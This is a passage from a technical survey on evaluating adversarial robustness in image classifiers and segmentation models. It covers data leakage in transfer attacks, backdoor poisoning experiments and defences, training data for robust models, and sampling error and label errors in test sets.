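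More recent patterns carry over to other networks as well as other datasets. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) used ImageNet images to fit universal patterns, with a perturbation budget of 12/255, against CLIP models, which match pictures with text. A single pattern fooled models it had not been fitted against, on other datasets and on other tasks such as image captioning. The patterns succeeded more often as the pool of surrogate models grew from 16 to 32 to 64.

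### Generators trained on paintings, comics and X-rays

Naseer and colleagues trained separate generators on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comic images, 10,000 chest X-rays and the 1.2 million ImageNet training images. They adjusted each generator to increase the errors a fixed, pretrained classifier made on the generator's altered images, and clipped every output to the perturbation budget. They then tested each generator on ImageNet photographs.

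The reported fooling rates reached up to about 99% for generators that had never seen an ImageNet photograph. But the fixed classifier used to train them was an ImageNet model, so the generators still learned about ImageNet from the classifier's gradients. A stricter test replaced that classifier with ChexNet, which diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The table shows how often each generator fooled VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier not used in its training, at an ℓ∞ budget of 10 brightness steps.

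| Images used to train the generator | Trained against ResNet-152, an ImageNet classifier | Trained against ChexNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 93.3% | not tested |
| Comics | 88.8% | 48.5% |
| Paintings | 85.9% | 47.1% |
| Chest X-rays | not tested | 40.8% |
| Random noise, with no generator | 23.6% | 23.6% |

Replacing ImageNet photographs with comics lowered the attack's success rate by only 4.4 percentage points, even though there were far fewer comics. Replacing the ImageNet classifier with ChexNet lowered it by about 40 points. The two classifiers also have different architectures, which may explain part of the larger drop. ImageNet may have influenced even the ChexNet results, because ChexNet's developers started from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

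A paper that describes an attack as trained on "paintings only" therefore needs to specify what its classifier was trained on. VGG-19 is also easy to fool. Against ResNet-50, the generator trained on X-rays and ChexNet reached 22.0%, barely above the 18.1% for random noise.

### Surrogate models and data leakage

Researchers can easily overlook a surrogate's training data because most of them download the model already trained. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 100 transfer attacks in the usual setting, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 1,000 ImageNet-compatible test images. A basic ten-step attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images, VGG-16 on 36.5% and a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture, on 7.5%. GRA, one of the stronger methods, reached 84.6%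 on VGG-16 and 46.3% on the transformer.

The surrogate and the ordinary target models in such tests have usually been trained on the same ImageNet images. This is data leakage, because the attacker benefits from information that a real outsider might not have. For example, a company may reveal which architecture it uses but keep its labelled images private. *PRADA* (2018) already noted that researchers typically demonstrated transfer on ImageNet in a setting that lets the attacker use the target's training data.

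*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveys 164 attacks that work without access to the target model's parameters. It sorts the attacks partly by the amount and quality of the attacker's data, and finds that few had been tested with no overlap between the attacker's data and the target's.

Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of overlap in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* by training surrogate and target models that shared 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of their training images. Each model learned from half of the dataset, so the amount of training data stayed constant as the overlap changed. They varied the share of common classes in a similar way and averaged five runs of each combination.

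The table shows the correlation between each kind of overlap and the attack's success, measured as the drop in the target's accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that success rose in a straight line with overlap, and a negative value means that success tended to fall as overlap increased. Mini-ImageNet has 100 ImageNet classes at 84 × 84 pixels.

| Dataset | Correlation with shared training images | Correlation with shared classes |
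|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.22 |

On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, sharing training images clearly made the attack look stronger than it would be for an outsider. On CIFAR-10 the trend went the other way, and Richards and colleagues have no explanation. The correlations don't show how large the changes were. Their budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR, so the pattern might differ at the smaller budget.

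Part of the irregularity came from classes that only the surrogate had. PGD may push an image towards the easiest wrong class, such as a similar breed of dog, which is useless if the target lacks that class. Richards and colleagues changed the attack to hide a random selection of the surrogate's classes and averaged the result over 100 selections at every step. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, the attack's success then depended very little on the number of shared classes and fell steadily as the models shared less data.

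An outsider with little data can still mount an effective attack. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020) describes an attacker with no access to the target, its training set or any large pretrained model. The researchers used only ten face images to train a surrogate and build each attack, and reduced a commercial celebrity-recognition system's accuracy from 100% to 15.4%.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarially trained surrogates produced more damaging transfer attacks than ordinary ones did. Ordinary targets classified 32.9% of the attacked images correctly on average when the surrogate was also ordinary, and well below that when it was adversarially trained. An attacker can therefore get a better surrogate by downloading a model published as a defence.

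### What a fair split looks like

A fair test keeps three sets of images apart: those that train the target, those that the attacker learns from, and those that measure the result. It also helps to train a second surrogate on the target's own images, because the difference between the two surrogates shows how much leakage contributes. For CIFAR-10, the split could look like this:

| Images | Use |
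|---|---|
| 25,000 training images, half of each class | train the target |
| The other 25,000 training images | train the outsider's surrogate, generator or universal pattern, and tune the attack |
| The target's 25,000 images again | train the comparison surrogate |
| 10,000 test images | measure both attacks once |

If the outsider's surrogate fools the target on 40% of test images and the comparison surrogate on 55%, leakage accounts for about 15 points. Both surrogates were trained on the same number of images, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. Several training runs are necessary because two surrogates can differ by chance.

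A target trained on half of CIFAR-10 will be less accurate than published models, so its scores are not comparable with theirs. On ImageNet, retraining the target may also take too much compute. A researcher can then keep a published target and train the surrogate on images from another source, but the result will mix the effect of leakage with the effects of other differences between the two datasets.

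As with validation sets, all pictures of one GTSRB sign or one Cityscapes city belong on the same side of the split. Pretraining can also create overlap despite a careful split. The FCN-8s network that Metzen and colleagues attacked, like many segmentation models, started from an ImageNet classifier. Two such models trained on different cities could still share more than a million ImageNet training images.

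The attacker's choices can also leak information about the target. If a researcher tries ten surrogates on the target and reports the best, the attacker has in effect had access to the target. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that the choice of surrogate can produce a high success rate under a permissive test, which overestimates how well the attack transfers. The researcher should choose the surrogate by testing candidates against a stand-in model trained on the attacker's own images.

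Attacks being compared also need the same data. Suya and colleagues found papers that compared a new attack with older ones that had less information. When they gave one older attack surrogate models too, the new attack's claimed advantage disappeared.

### Backdoor attacks change the training set

In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters the target model's training data. For segmentation, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small checkerboard, to some training images and changes the labels of one class, for example from car to road. The trained model works almost normally until the trigger appears, and then labels cars as road. The trigger may be plainly visible, so the usual perturbation budgets don't apply.

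Brosch and Maag tested such attacks on Cityscapes, VOC and ADE20K with a poisoning rate of 10%. If that means a tenth of all training images, they poisoned about 300 images on Cityscapes and 2,000 on ADE20K. They measured attack success as the percentage of the victim class's pixels that the model labelled as the attacker's chosen class when the trigger was present. They then applied their defence, RePAIR, which looks for pixels where the model's internal features still indicate one class but its output indicates another, and corrects them without retraining the model.

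The table gives the range for the five attacks that they ran on all three datasets, against two common segmentation networks.

| Dataset | Label change | DeepLabV3+, no defence | DeepLabV3+, RePAIR | SegFormer, no defence | SegFormer, RePAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | car to road | 60.8–97.4% | 1.0–2.4% | 26.4–89.2% | 0–0.5% |
| VOC | person to background | 12.2–99.7% | 5.4–19.7% | 4.8–98.4% | 0.1–0.5% |
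| ADE20K | car to road | 2.4–3.2% | not applied | 2.4–4.9% | not applied |

The model trained on ADE20K did not learn the backdoor. Even a model trained on clean data labels some car pixels as road, so the attack success rate of a few per cent in the table may reflect ordinary mistakes. Brosch and Maag therefore call ADE20K a negative control for attack effectiveness, meaning a case that shows what the success measure looks like without a working attack. They didn't run RePAIR on it because lowering the rate from 3% to 1% would not show that the defence had removed a backdoor.

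The same caution applies to some of their VOC results. Three of the five attacks on SegFormer succeeded on only 4.8 to 7.3% of pixels before any defence, not far above the highest ADE20K figure, so RePAIR's near-zero scores against them are weak evidence. The other two attacks succeeded on over 95% of pixels before any defence, so their results are much more convincing. Measuring how often an unpoisoned model makes the same mistake on the same triggered images would show how much of each score the backdoor caused.

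The experiments don't show why the attacks failed on ADE20K. Its 150 classes and varied scenes may make the link between trigger and label harder to learn, or the triggers may have needed different settings. The failure is therefore not evidence that models trained on ADE20K are safe from backdoors.

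## Choosing the training data for robust models

Adversarial training needs far more images than ordinary training. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are enough for about 95% accuracy on unaltered test images, but the network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained on them classified only 45.8% of test images correctly under attack. Researchers have since added half a million photographs from other sources, and then hundreds of millions of generated images.

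### Why robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that the gap exists even in a very simple setting. In their Gaussian model, each "image" is a list of d numbers and belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1. The centre of class +1 is a vector θ of length √d, so its values are typically about 1 in size, and the centre of class −1 is −θ. Each example is its class centre plus random noise:

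x = y·θ + σ·z

Here z is a vector of independent standard normal draws, and σ sets the noise level, which can be as high as a constant times d^(1/4). With that much noise, a single value barely helps tell the classes apart, so a classifier has to add up weak evidence from all d values.

One labelled example is enough to learn to classify unaltered examples. The learner uses w = y·x as its estimate of θ and predicts the class of a new example x′ from the sign of the weighted sum w·x′. The noise mostly cancels out in the sum, so with high probability the classifier is wrong at most 1% of the time.

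An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can stop the noise from cancelling. Moving every value by ε in the harmful direction changes the sum by ε times the total absolute size of w. Since w is mostly noise of size σ, the change is roughly ε·σ·d, while the true signal is only about d. The attack therefore succeeds once ε·σ is larger than about 1. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in w to σ/√n, so the learner needs n to be about ε²σ². At the highest noise level, σ² is proportional to √d, which gives

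n ≥ c·ε²·√d

where c is a constant and ε lies between ¼·d^(−1/4) and ¼.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this requirement. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, every algorithm has an expected error of almost 50% under attack, no better than always answering +1. At a fixed ε, the number of examples needed grows with the square root of d, the number of values in an image. An ImageNet crop has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR image, so it would need seven times as many examples. The formula can't predict how many images a real dataset needs, because photographs are far more complicated than the two noisy clusters it was derived for.

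The number of training examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. If every value is either −1 or +1, a classifier can undo any change smaller than 1 by rounding, and a single example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues tested this by putting a fixed rounding-like layer at the front of their networks. With this layer, the networks needed far fewer training images on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but the layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

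### The gap on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10

Schmidt and colleagues measured this gap on real images by training networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN and attacking them with 20 steps of PGD. On all three datasets, the networks needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy on unaltered images. The difference is clearest on SVHN because it has more than 600,000 training images. Accuracy on its unaltered test images levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did.

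CIFAR-10 is too small for robustness to carry over well from training images to test images. A network trained on its full training set classified nearly every attacked training image correctly, but only 47% of attacked test images and about 87% of unaltered ones. The network was large enough to fit the attacked images, so the likely problem was a shortage of examples. A similar experiment on MNIST gave about 90% accuracy on attacked images, with only a small gap between training and test images.

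### Half a million unlabelled photographs

Labelling images by hand is expensive, but Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, found that extra images improve robustness even without human labels. They used the TRADES training loss, which is the sum of two terms. The first is the usual cross-entropy on the unaltered image. The second penalises any difference between the model's predictions for the image and for its attacked version, so it needs no label.

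Their method has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh class for everything else.
2. Use its scores to pick 50,000 images per class from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 came from, leaving out any that closely match a CIFAR-10 test image.
3. Label the 500,000 chosen images with an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10. These machine-made labels are called pseudo-labels.
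4. Run adversarial training on the original and the new images together.

At ε = 8/255, the resulting model had 62.5% robust accuracy under the strongest attack tested, compared with 55.4% for TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. The extra images did not improve robustness without adversarial training. An ordinary model trained on the same data had 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

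The 531,131 extra images in SVHN have true labels, so they can be used to measure how much wrong pseudo-labels reduce robustness. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with the true labels, so adding the images gave nearly all of the gain even without their true labels.

The extra images have to resemble the original ones. In a version of the Gaussian model where only half of the unlabelled examples are relevant, learning requires twice as many relevant examples as when all are relevant, and so four times as many examples in total. Real networks were less sensitive to irrelevant images. Carmon and colleagues still saw a noticeable gain when half of the added pictures were random Tiny Images.

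How researchers select the images also affects the result. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) repeated the selection with a different classifier and gained 0.71 percentage points of robust accuracy from the same number of images. Going from 200,000 to 500,000 images added 1.83 points. Adding more images beyond that should help less, because lower-ranked images are less likely to show any CIFAR-10 class.

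Tiny Images is no longer a good source for new work because it was retracted, and the 500,000 images selected from it may contain some of the same sensitive content.

### Images from diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Researchers can train one on CIFAR-10 alone, then generate as many labeled images of frogs or trucks as they like. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with zero to 50 million of these images. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The last column adds the paper's own method, which uses the diffusion model in a second way.

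| Synthetic images | Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | With diffusion features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 200 | 84.62% | 55.27% | 57.71% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% | 64.09% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% | 67.86% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2, a transformer | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% | 72.03% |

Robust accuracy rises by 16 points from the first row to the last, but the network and the length of training also change. The two middle rows use the same network and differ by four points. The model with 20 million images trained six times as long, but this probably explains only part of the gain, because doubling the training time with 1 million images, to 800 epochs, raised robust accuracy by just 0.6 points.

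The synthetic images help even though the diffusion model learned from the same 50,000 photographs that the classifier already has. One reason is that adversarial training tends to overfit. After a certain point, robust accuracy on test images falls even though the training loss is still improving. A constant supply of new images makes it harder for the network to memorise its training set. Another possible reason, mentioned by Huang and colleagues, is that images from diffusion models are easier to classify than real ones. They suspect that image quality matters less than researchers have assumed.

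Their own method gives the diffusion model a slightly noisy copy of each training image and records the activations partway through the network. An extra loss term then pushes the classifier's features for the attacked image towards these activations. The diffusion model isn't needed after training. The method added 2.4 points of robust accuracy without synthetic images but only 0.6 to 0.7 points with them, so using the diffusion model for activations and using it for synthetic images seem to have overlapping benefits.

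Synthetic images also help on ImageNet. Training with 4 million of them raised the robust accuracy of a ConvNeXt-B model at 4/255 from 49.40% to 54.34%, and the diffusion features raised it to 56.42%. All of these models already drew on a great deal of outside data before adversarial training, because they started from DINOv3, a network pretrained on a much larger image collection.

### A scaling law for model size, image count and image quality

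Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, worked out the limits of this approach on CIFAR-10. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality.

They measured the quality of the generated images by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A pretrained network converts real and generated images into lists of features, and FID measures how far apart the averages and spreads of the two sets of features are. A lower FID is better, and 0 means the averages and spreads match exactly. The seven settings had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54.

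Their formula predicts the test loss L, which combines the loss on unaltered images with the loss on images attacked at 8/255:

L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′

- A / N^α is the loss caused by limited model size, where N is the number of parameters, A = 6.69 and α = 0.24. Doubling the model's size reduces this term by about 15%.
- B′ / D^β is the loss caused by having too few images, where D is the number of images and β = 0.23. Doubling the number of images also reduces this term by about 15%.
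- E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited images. It equals 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16, so it is higher when the images are worse.

Image quality also affects the middle term, because B′ = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^(−0.28). Better images make B′ larger, so adding good images reduces the loss more than adding poor ones.

With the largest model, 100 million images and an FID of 1.65, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56, which sum to a loss L of 0.73. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to robust accuracy with the linear formula accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, which gives 71% here. This is accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, and AutoAttack scores are usually about one point lower. Doubling the number of images would add about 1.2 points, and doubling the model's size would add about 0.7.

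Most of the loss comes from E′, which only better images can reduce. The table shows the highest accuracy the formula allows at three levels of image quality, for any model and dataset size.

| FID | Remaining loss E′ | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 14.26 | 0.74 | about 70% |
| 1.65 | 0.56 | about 84% |
| 0 | 0.48 | about 90% |

The first row is the least certain because the line that converts loss to accuracy comes from models trained on the best images. All three rows are extrapolations far beyond any model the researchers trained.

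### The record models and the 90% ceiling

The scaling law also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and the number of images. With good images, the two should grow at about the same rate, so each should roughly triple when computation increases tenfold. With the worst images, a larger share of the computation should go towards increasing model size.

By this standard, the previous record holder was too big for its dataset. It had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack after training on 50 million synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network less than a third the size on more images, and it reached 71.59%.

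Their best model, a WideResNet-94-16, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unaltered images. They trained it on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million synthetic images and the original CIFAR-10 training set, with one real image for every seven synthetic ones. Each real image therefore appeared about 1,250 times during training, and each synthetic image once or twice.

Another of their models reached 71.7% after training only on synthetic images. It still depended on CIFAR-10, because the generators were trained on it. The two-point gap between this model and the best one doesn't measure how much the real images contributed, because the synthetic-only model used each image once and so had a shorter training run.

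The ceiling of about 90% predicted by Bartoldson and colleagues assumes perfect synthetic images. Their small human study also found a limit near 90%, because some attacked images no longer show their labelled class. Even getting close to the predicted ceiling would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations, several hundred million times as many as their best model needed. They conclude that progress will have to come from better training methods and architectures.

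### Much larger datasets without adversarial training

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) examines whether larger training sets make vision models more robust. It tests 36 published models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks use no gradients and have no perturbation budget. They include random colour changes, geometric patterns laid over the picture, blur and other corruptions, and artistic versions of the same objects.

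The attacks' success rate was on average 3.2 percentage points lower for every tenfold increase in training images, but models with more training data also tend to be larger. When the researchers separated the two factors, ten times as many images lowered the success rate by only 0.46 points, while ten times as many parameters lowered it by 12.5. By this estimate, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would lower the success rate by two points if the model stayed the same size.

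The quality of the images seems to matter more than their number. The most robust model was the largest version of DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. The attacks succeeded against it 10.3% of the time, about half the rate the formula predicts for a model with its size and amount of data. Two models with about 155 times as much training data were almost as robust. Most of the CLIP models, which learn from pictures and captions collected from the web, were less robust than expected for the size of their datasets. DINOv2 also uses a different training method from CLIP, so careful selection may not be the whole explanation.

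These results don't carry over to PGD or AutoAttack. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks for future work, and the ordinary model that Carmon and colleagues trained on 550,000 images had no robustness to them.

### Distilled datasets

The synthetic training sets of Li and colleagues are at the opposite extreme in size, with 1 to 50 images per class. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, with PGD at a budget of only 2/255.

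| Images per class | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 35.0% | 40.9% | 48.3% | 56.5% | 64.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 23.8% | 26.2% | 29.1% | 28.1% | 27.0% |

Clean accuracy keeps rising as the distilled set grows, but robust accuracy peaks at ten images per class, or 100 in all. Li and colleagues think larger sets place more examples close to the boundaries between classes, where small changes can alter the prediction.

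Models trained on distilled sets score far below those trained on full-size datasets. At the same 2/255 budget, the model trained without synthetic images in Huang and colleagues' comparison had 78.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger test. That model is also a much larger network, so the number of images explains only part of the difference. Distilled sets are useful for studying how little data a model can learn from, or for training when storage is very limited, but they do not yet produce strong defences.

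### Starting segmentation models from a robust classifier

Segmentation datasets have far fewer labelled images than classification datasets, because outlining objects takes much longer than naming them. Even ADE20K, the largest of the three main segmentation datasets, has 20,210 training images, compared with ImageNet's 1.28 million. Each mask labels hundreds of thousands of pixels, but neighbouring pixels usually show the same object, so these labels can't replace a wider variety of scenes.

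The methods that worked for CIFAR-10 are also harder to apply to segmentation. When a diffusion model generates an image of a horse, the image comes with the label "horse" but no outline of the animal. Pseudo-labels would have to come from another segmentation model, which is likely to make mistakes along the edges of objects. Croce and colleagues suggest that unlabelled and synthetic data might help segmentation, but they didn't test either.

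Instead, they made better use of ImageNet by starting their segmentation models from a classifier that had already gone through adversarial training, rather than from the usual ordinary ImageNet classifier. The table compares the two starting points for the same network, UPerNet with ConvNeXt-T, under their SEA attack.

| Dataset | Starting classifier | PGD steps in training | Epochs | Clean pixel accuracy | mIoU at 4/255 | mIoU at 8/255 |
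|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | ordinary | 2 | 50 | 93.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| VOC | robust | 2 | 50 | 92.9% | 60.8% | 21.0% |
| VOC | ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9% | 59.0% | 28.2% |
| VOC | robust | 5 | 50 | 92.7% | 64.9% | 34.6% |
| VOC | ordinary | 5 | 300 | 92.8% | 64.8% | 35.1% |
| ADE20K | ordinary | 2 | 128 | 73.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ADE20K | robust | 2 | 128 | 72.0% | 15.1% | 1.9% |
| ADE20K | ordinary | 5 | 128 | 68.0% | 12.8% | 3.3% |
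| ADE20K | robust | 5 | 128 | 70.5% | 17.2% | 4.9% |
| ADE20K | robust | 5 | 32 | 68.8% | 13.7% | 5.0% |

With two PGD steps, whether adversarial training works at all depends on the classifier it starts from. With five steps and equal training time, starting from a robust classifier rather than an ordinary one adds about 6 points of mIoU on VOC and 1.5 to 4.5 on ADE20K, and also raises clean pixel accuracy. On VOC, the model that started from an ordinary classifier needed 300 epochs to match what the robust start achieved in 50. On ADE20K, 32 epochs from a robust classifier gave better robustness than 128 from an ordinary one.

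These savings exclude the compute used to make the ImageNet classifier robust. The 50-epoch run on VOC processes about 425,000 images in total, a third of a single ImageNet epoch. The method needs little compute because other researchers have already trained and published robust classifiers. Since both starting classifiers were trained on ImageNet, the gain comes from adversarial training on those images, not from having more images.

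### How to report extra data

A paper should list all the images that influenced the final model, including those used to train its starting weights, its image generator or the classifier that made its pseudo-labels. The table lists them for the best CIFAR-10 model from Bartoldson and colleagues and for the five-step VOC model with the robust start.

| What to report | CIFAR-10 classifier | VOC segmentation model |
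|---|---|---|
| Labelled images from the dataset itself | 50,000 | 8,498 |
| Added images | 300 million synthetic, FID 1.65 to 1.82 | none |
| Data behind the added images | CIFAR-10 | none |
| Starting weights | random | classifier adversarially trained on ImageNet |
| Total samples in training | 500 million | about 425,000 |

Leaving out these details can make a result hard to interpret. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, trained segmentation models against a new attack that starts with the pixels the model is least sure of. On VOC, their DeepLabv3 model had an mIoU of 26.59% under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, compared with 25.13% after training against ordinary PGD. They name the network's backbone, ResNet-50, but not its starting weights, and they don't give the number of VOC training images, which could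 be 1,464 or 10,582. Starting from a robust classifier can add several points, more than the 1.46-point gain they report.

A paper that introduces both a new training method and new data should test the method without the new data. Carmon and colleagues could credit their seven-point gain to the added photographs because they had a result for the same method on CIFAR-10 alone. If such a test takes too much compute, the fairest comparison is with earlier models that used the same extra images and the same starting weights.

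## Selecting test images and checking their labels

After training a model, the researcher chooses which images to attack. RobustBench uses all 10,000 test images from each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Attacking all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take too long because AutoAttack is slow. Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours on one graphics card to test a single CIFAR-10 network with it. For ImageNet, they drew 5,000 validation images at random and published the image numbers so that everyone attacks the same ones.

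Slower tests use fewer images, often 500 or 1,000. These tests include attacks that query the model thousands of times per image, and formal verification, which produces proofs of robustness called certificates. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tests whether language models can break published defences, requires each attack to produce 1,000 images.

Papers on transfer attacks often use 1,000 images from a NIPS 2017 competition. The organisers collected new pictures and labelled them with ImageNet's classes, so the set is called "ImageNet-compatible". Scores on it are not directly comparable with scores on ImageNet's own validation images.

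| Number of images | Typical use | 95% interval at 70% robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | full CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 test set | ±0.9 points |
| 5,000 | RobustBench's ImageNet subset | ±1.3 points |
| 1,000 | slow attacks, transfer attacks | ±2.8 points |
| 500 | certificates, very slow attacks | ±4.0 points |

### Sampling error

The last column of the table shows how far a score could be from the true value just because of which images were drawn. For a robust accuracy p measured on n images, the 95% interval is about

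± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.7 and n = 10,000, the square root is 0.0046, which gives ±0.9 percentage points. With 1,000 images, it is 0.0145, which gives ±2.8 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many images. The formula accounts only for random sampling error, not for errors caused by a weak attack or wrong labels.

Many gaps between published models are smaller than this. The RobustBench page on PyPI, the Python package index, lists the top two ImageNet models with robust accuracies of 59.68% and 59.56%, a difference of six images out of 5,000.

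Testing two models on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually easy sample helps both. Whether a lead is convincing then depends on how many images only one model succeeds on. Suppose there are 600 of these, and the first model succeeds on 303 and the second on 297. Chance alone would often produce a bigger gap. A lead of six images would be convincing only if the models disagreed on fewer than about ten images.

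The attack's own randomness matters much less. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four models, and the standard deviation of robust accuracy never exceeded 0.02 points. Software had a larger effect, as different versions of the PyTorch libraries changed the clean accuracy of the same ImageNet model by up to 0.16 points, or eight images, which is more than the gap between the top two models. This is probably because the versions resize images slightly differently.

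### The same models on two ImageNet samples

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared robust classifiers with people in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They list AutoAttack scores on 1,000 random ImageNet validation images for two models downloaded from RobustBench, at the leaderboard's perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Model | Clean, 1,000 images | Clean, RobustBench's 5,000 | Robust, 1,000 images | Robust, RobustBench's 5,000 |
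|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 78.92% | 62.3% | 59.56% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 78.02% | 60.1% | 58.48% |

All four scores are higher on the smaller sample, and Swin-L's robust accuracy is 2.7 points higher. Sampling error could explain that difference, since the 95% interval for 1,000 images at 60% accuracy is ±3.0 points. Both models were tested on the same 1,000 images, which may be a little easier than average, so their results aren't independent evidence.

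But a reader who compared the 62.3% with the leaderboard would think that Swin-L had beaten the top model by 2.6 points. A paper that tests a new model on 1,000 images should therefore test the older models on the same 1,000, rather than copy their scores from RobustBench.

### Counting only images that the model first gets right

Many attack papers leave out images that the model misclassifies before the attack. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure the attack, since the model is already wrong on these images. In *AutoAdvExBench*, an attack that returns every image unchanged leaves an accuracy of 85.8%. If every error counted as a success, this attack would have a success rate of 14.2%.

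The choice can also reverse the ranking of two defences. The table gives figures from PyPI for two CIFAR-100 models at 8/255. MixedNUTS combines an accurate network with a robust one, and DKL is a WideResNet-28-10 trained with the decoupled Kullback-Leibler divergence loss.

| | MixedNUTS | DKL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 8,308 | 7,385 |
| Still correct after it | 4,180 | 3,918 |
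| Robust accuracy | 41.8% | 39.2% |
| Errors after the attack, as a share of all 10,000 images | 58.2% | 60.8% |
| Attack success on images first classified correctly | 4,128/8,308 = 49.7% | 3,467/7,385 = 46.9% |

MixedNUTS classifies more attacked images correctly than DKL, but the attack also has a higher success rate against it. Before the attack, MixedNUTS classifies 923 more images correctly than DKL, and the attack removes most of that lead. DKL misclassifies many difficult images even before the attack, and these are not counted in the attack's success rate, so a defence can look better on this measure by being less accurate.

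Robust accuracy over all test images is the safer measure for comparing defences. When comparing attacks on one model, it also works to count only the images that the model classifies correctly, because these are the same for every attack. Papers that attack several models sometimes keep only the images that all the models classify correctly. This tests every model on the same images, but it selects easy ones, and adding one weak model changes the selection. When there is one model, readers can convert between the two measures if the paper reports clean accuracy and the number of images kept.

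### Wrong labels

A good model is usually marked wrong on a mislabeled image even before any attack, which lowers both clean and robust accuracy. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten datasets for incorrect labels. They used a trained model's predictions to flag suspicious images, then showed each one to five workers on Mechanical Turk. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

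| Test set | Images flagged | Errors confirmed | Share of test set | Workers agreed on a different label | Workers agreed that both labels fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 0.15% | 10 | none listed |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% | 18 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% | 318 | 20 |
| ImageNet (validation) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% | 1,428 | 597 |

In the remaining cases, the workers either agreed that neither label fitted or did not agree. These cases make up 36 of the 54 errors in CIFAR-10, so most of the errors there are unclear pictures rather than obvious mistakes, such as a clear picture of a cat labelled "dog".

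The search missed errors in images that the model didn't flag. Experts reviewed a random sample of unflagged ImageNet images and found problems in 16% of them, so Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate of the validation set's error rate to nearly 20%. In more than half of these problem images, both the given label and another label were correct. ImageNet's organisers accepted such images, which helps explain why their own check found so few errors.

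Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that 15% to 21% of validation images show objects from several classes. They also found that relabelling is hard. About 57% of the validation images had been checked by more than one earlier study, but the studies agreed on a label for only 33% of the whole set. Where they agreed, the original label was right nearly 94% of the time.

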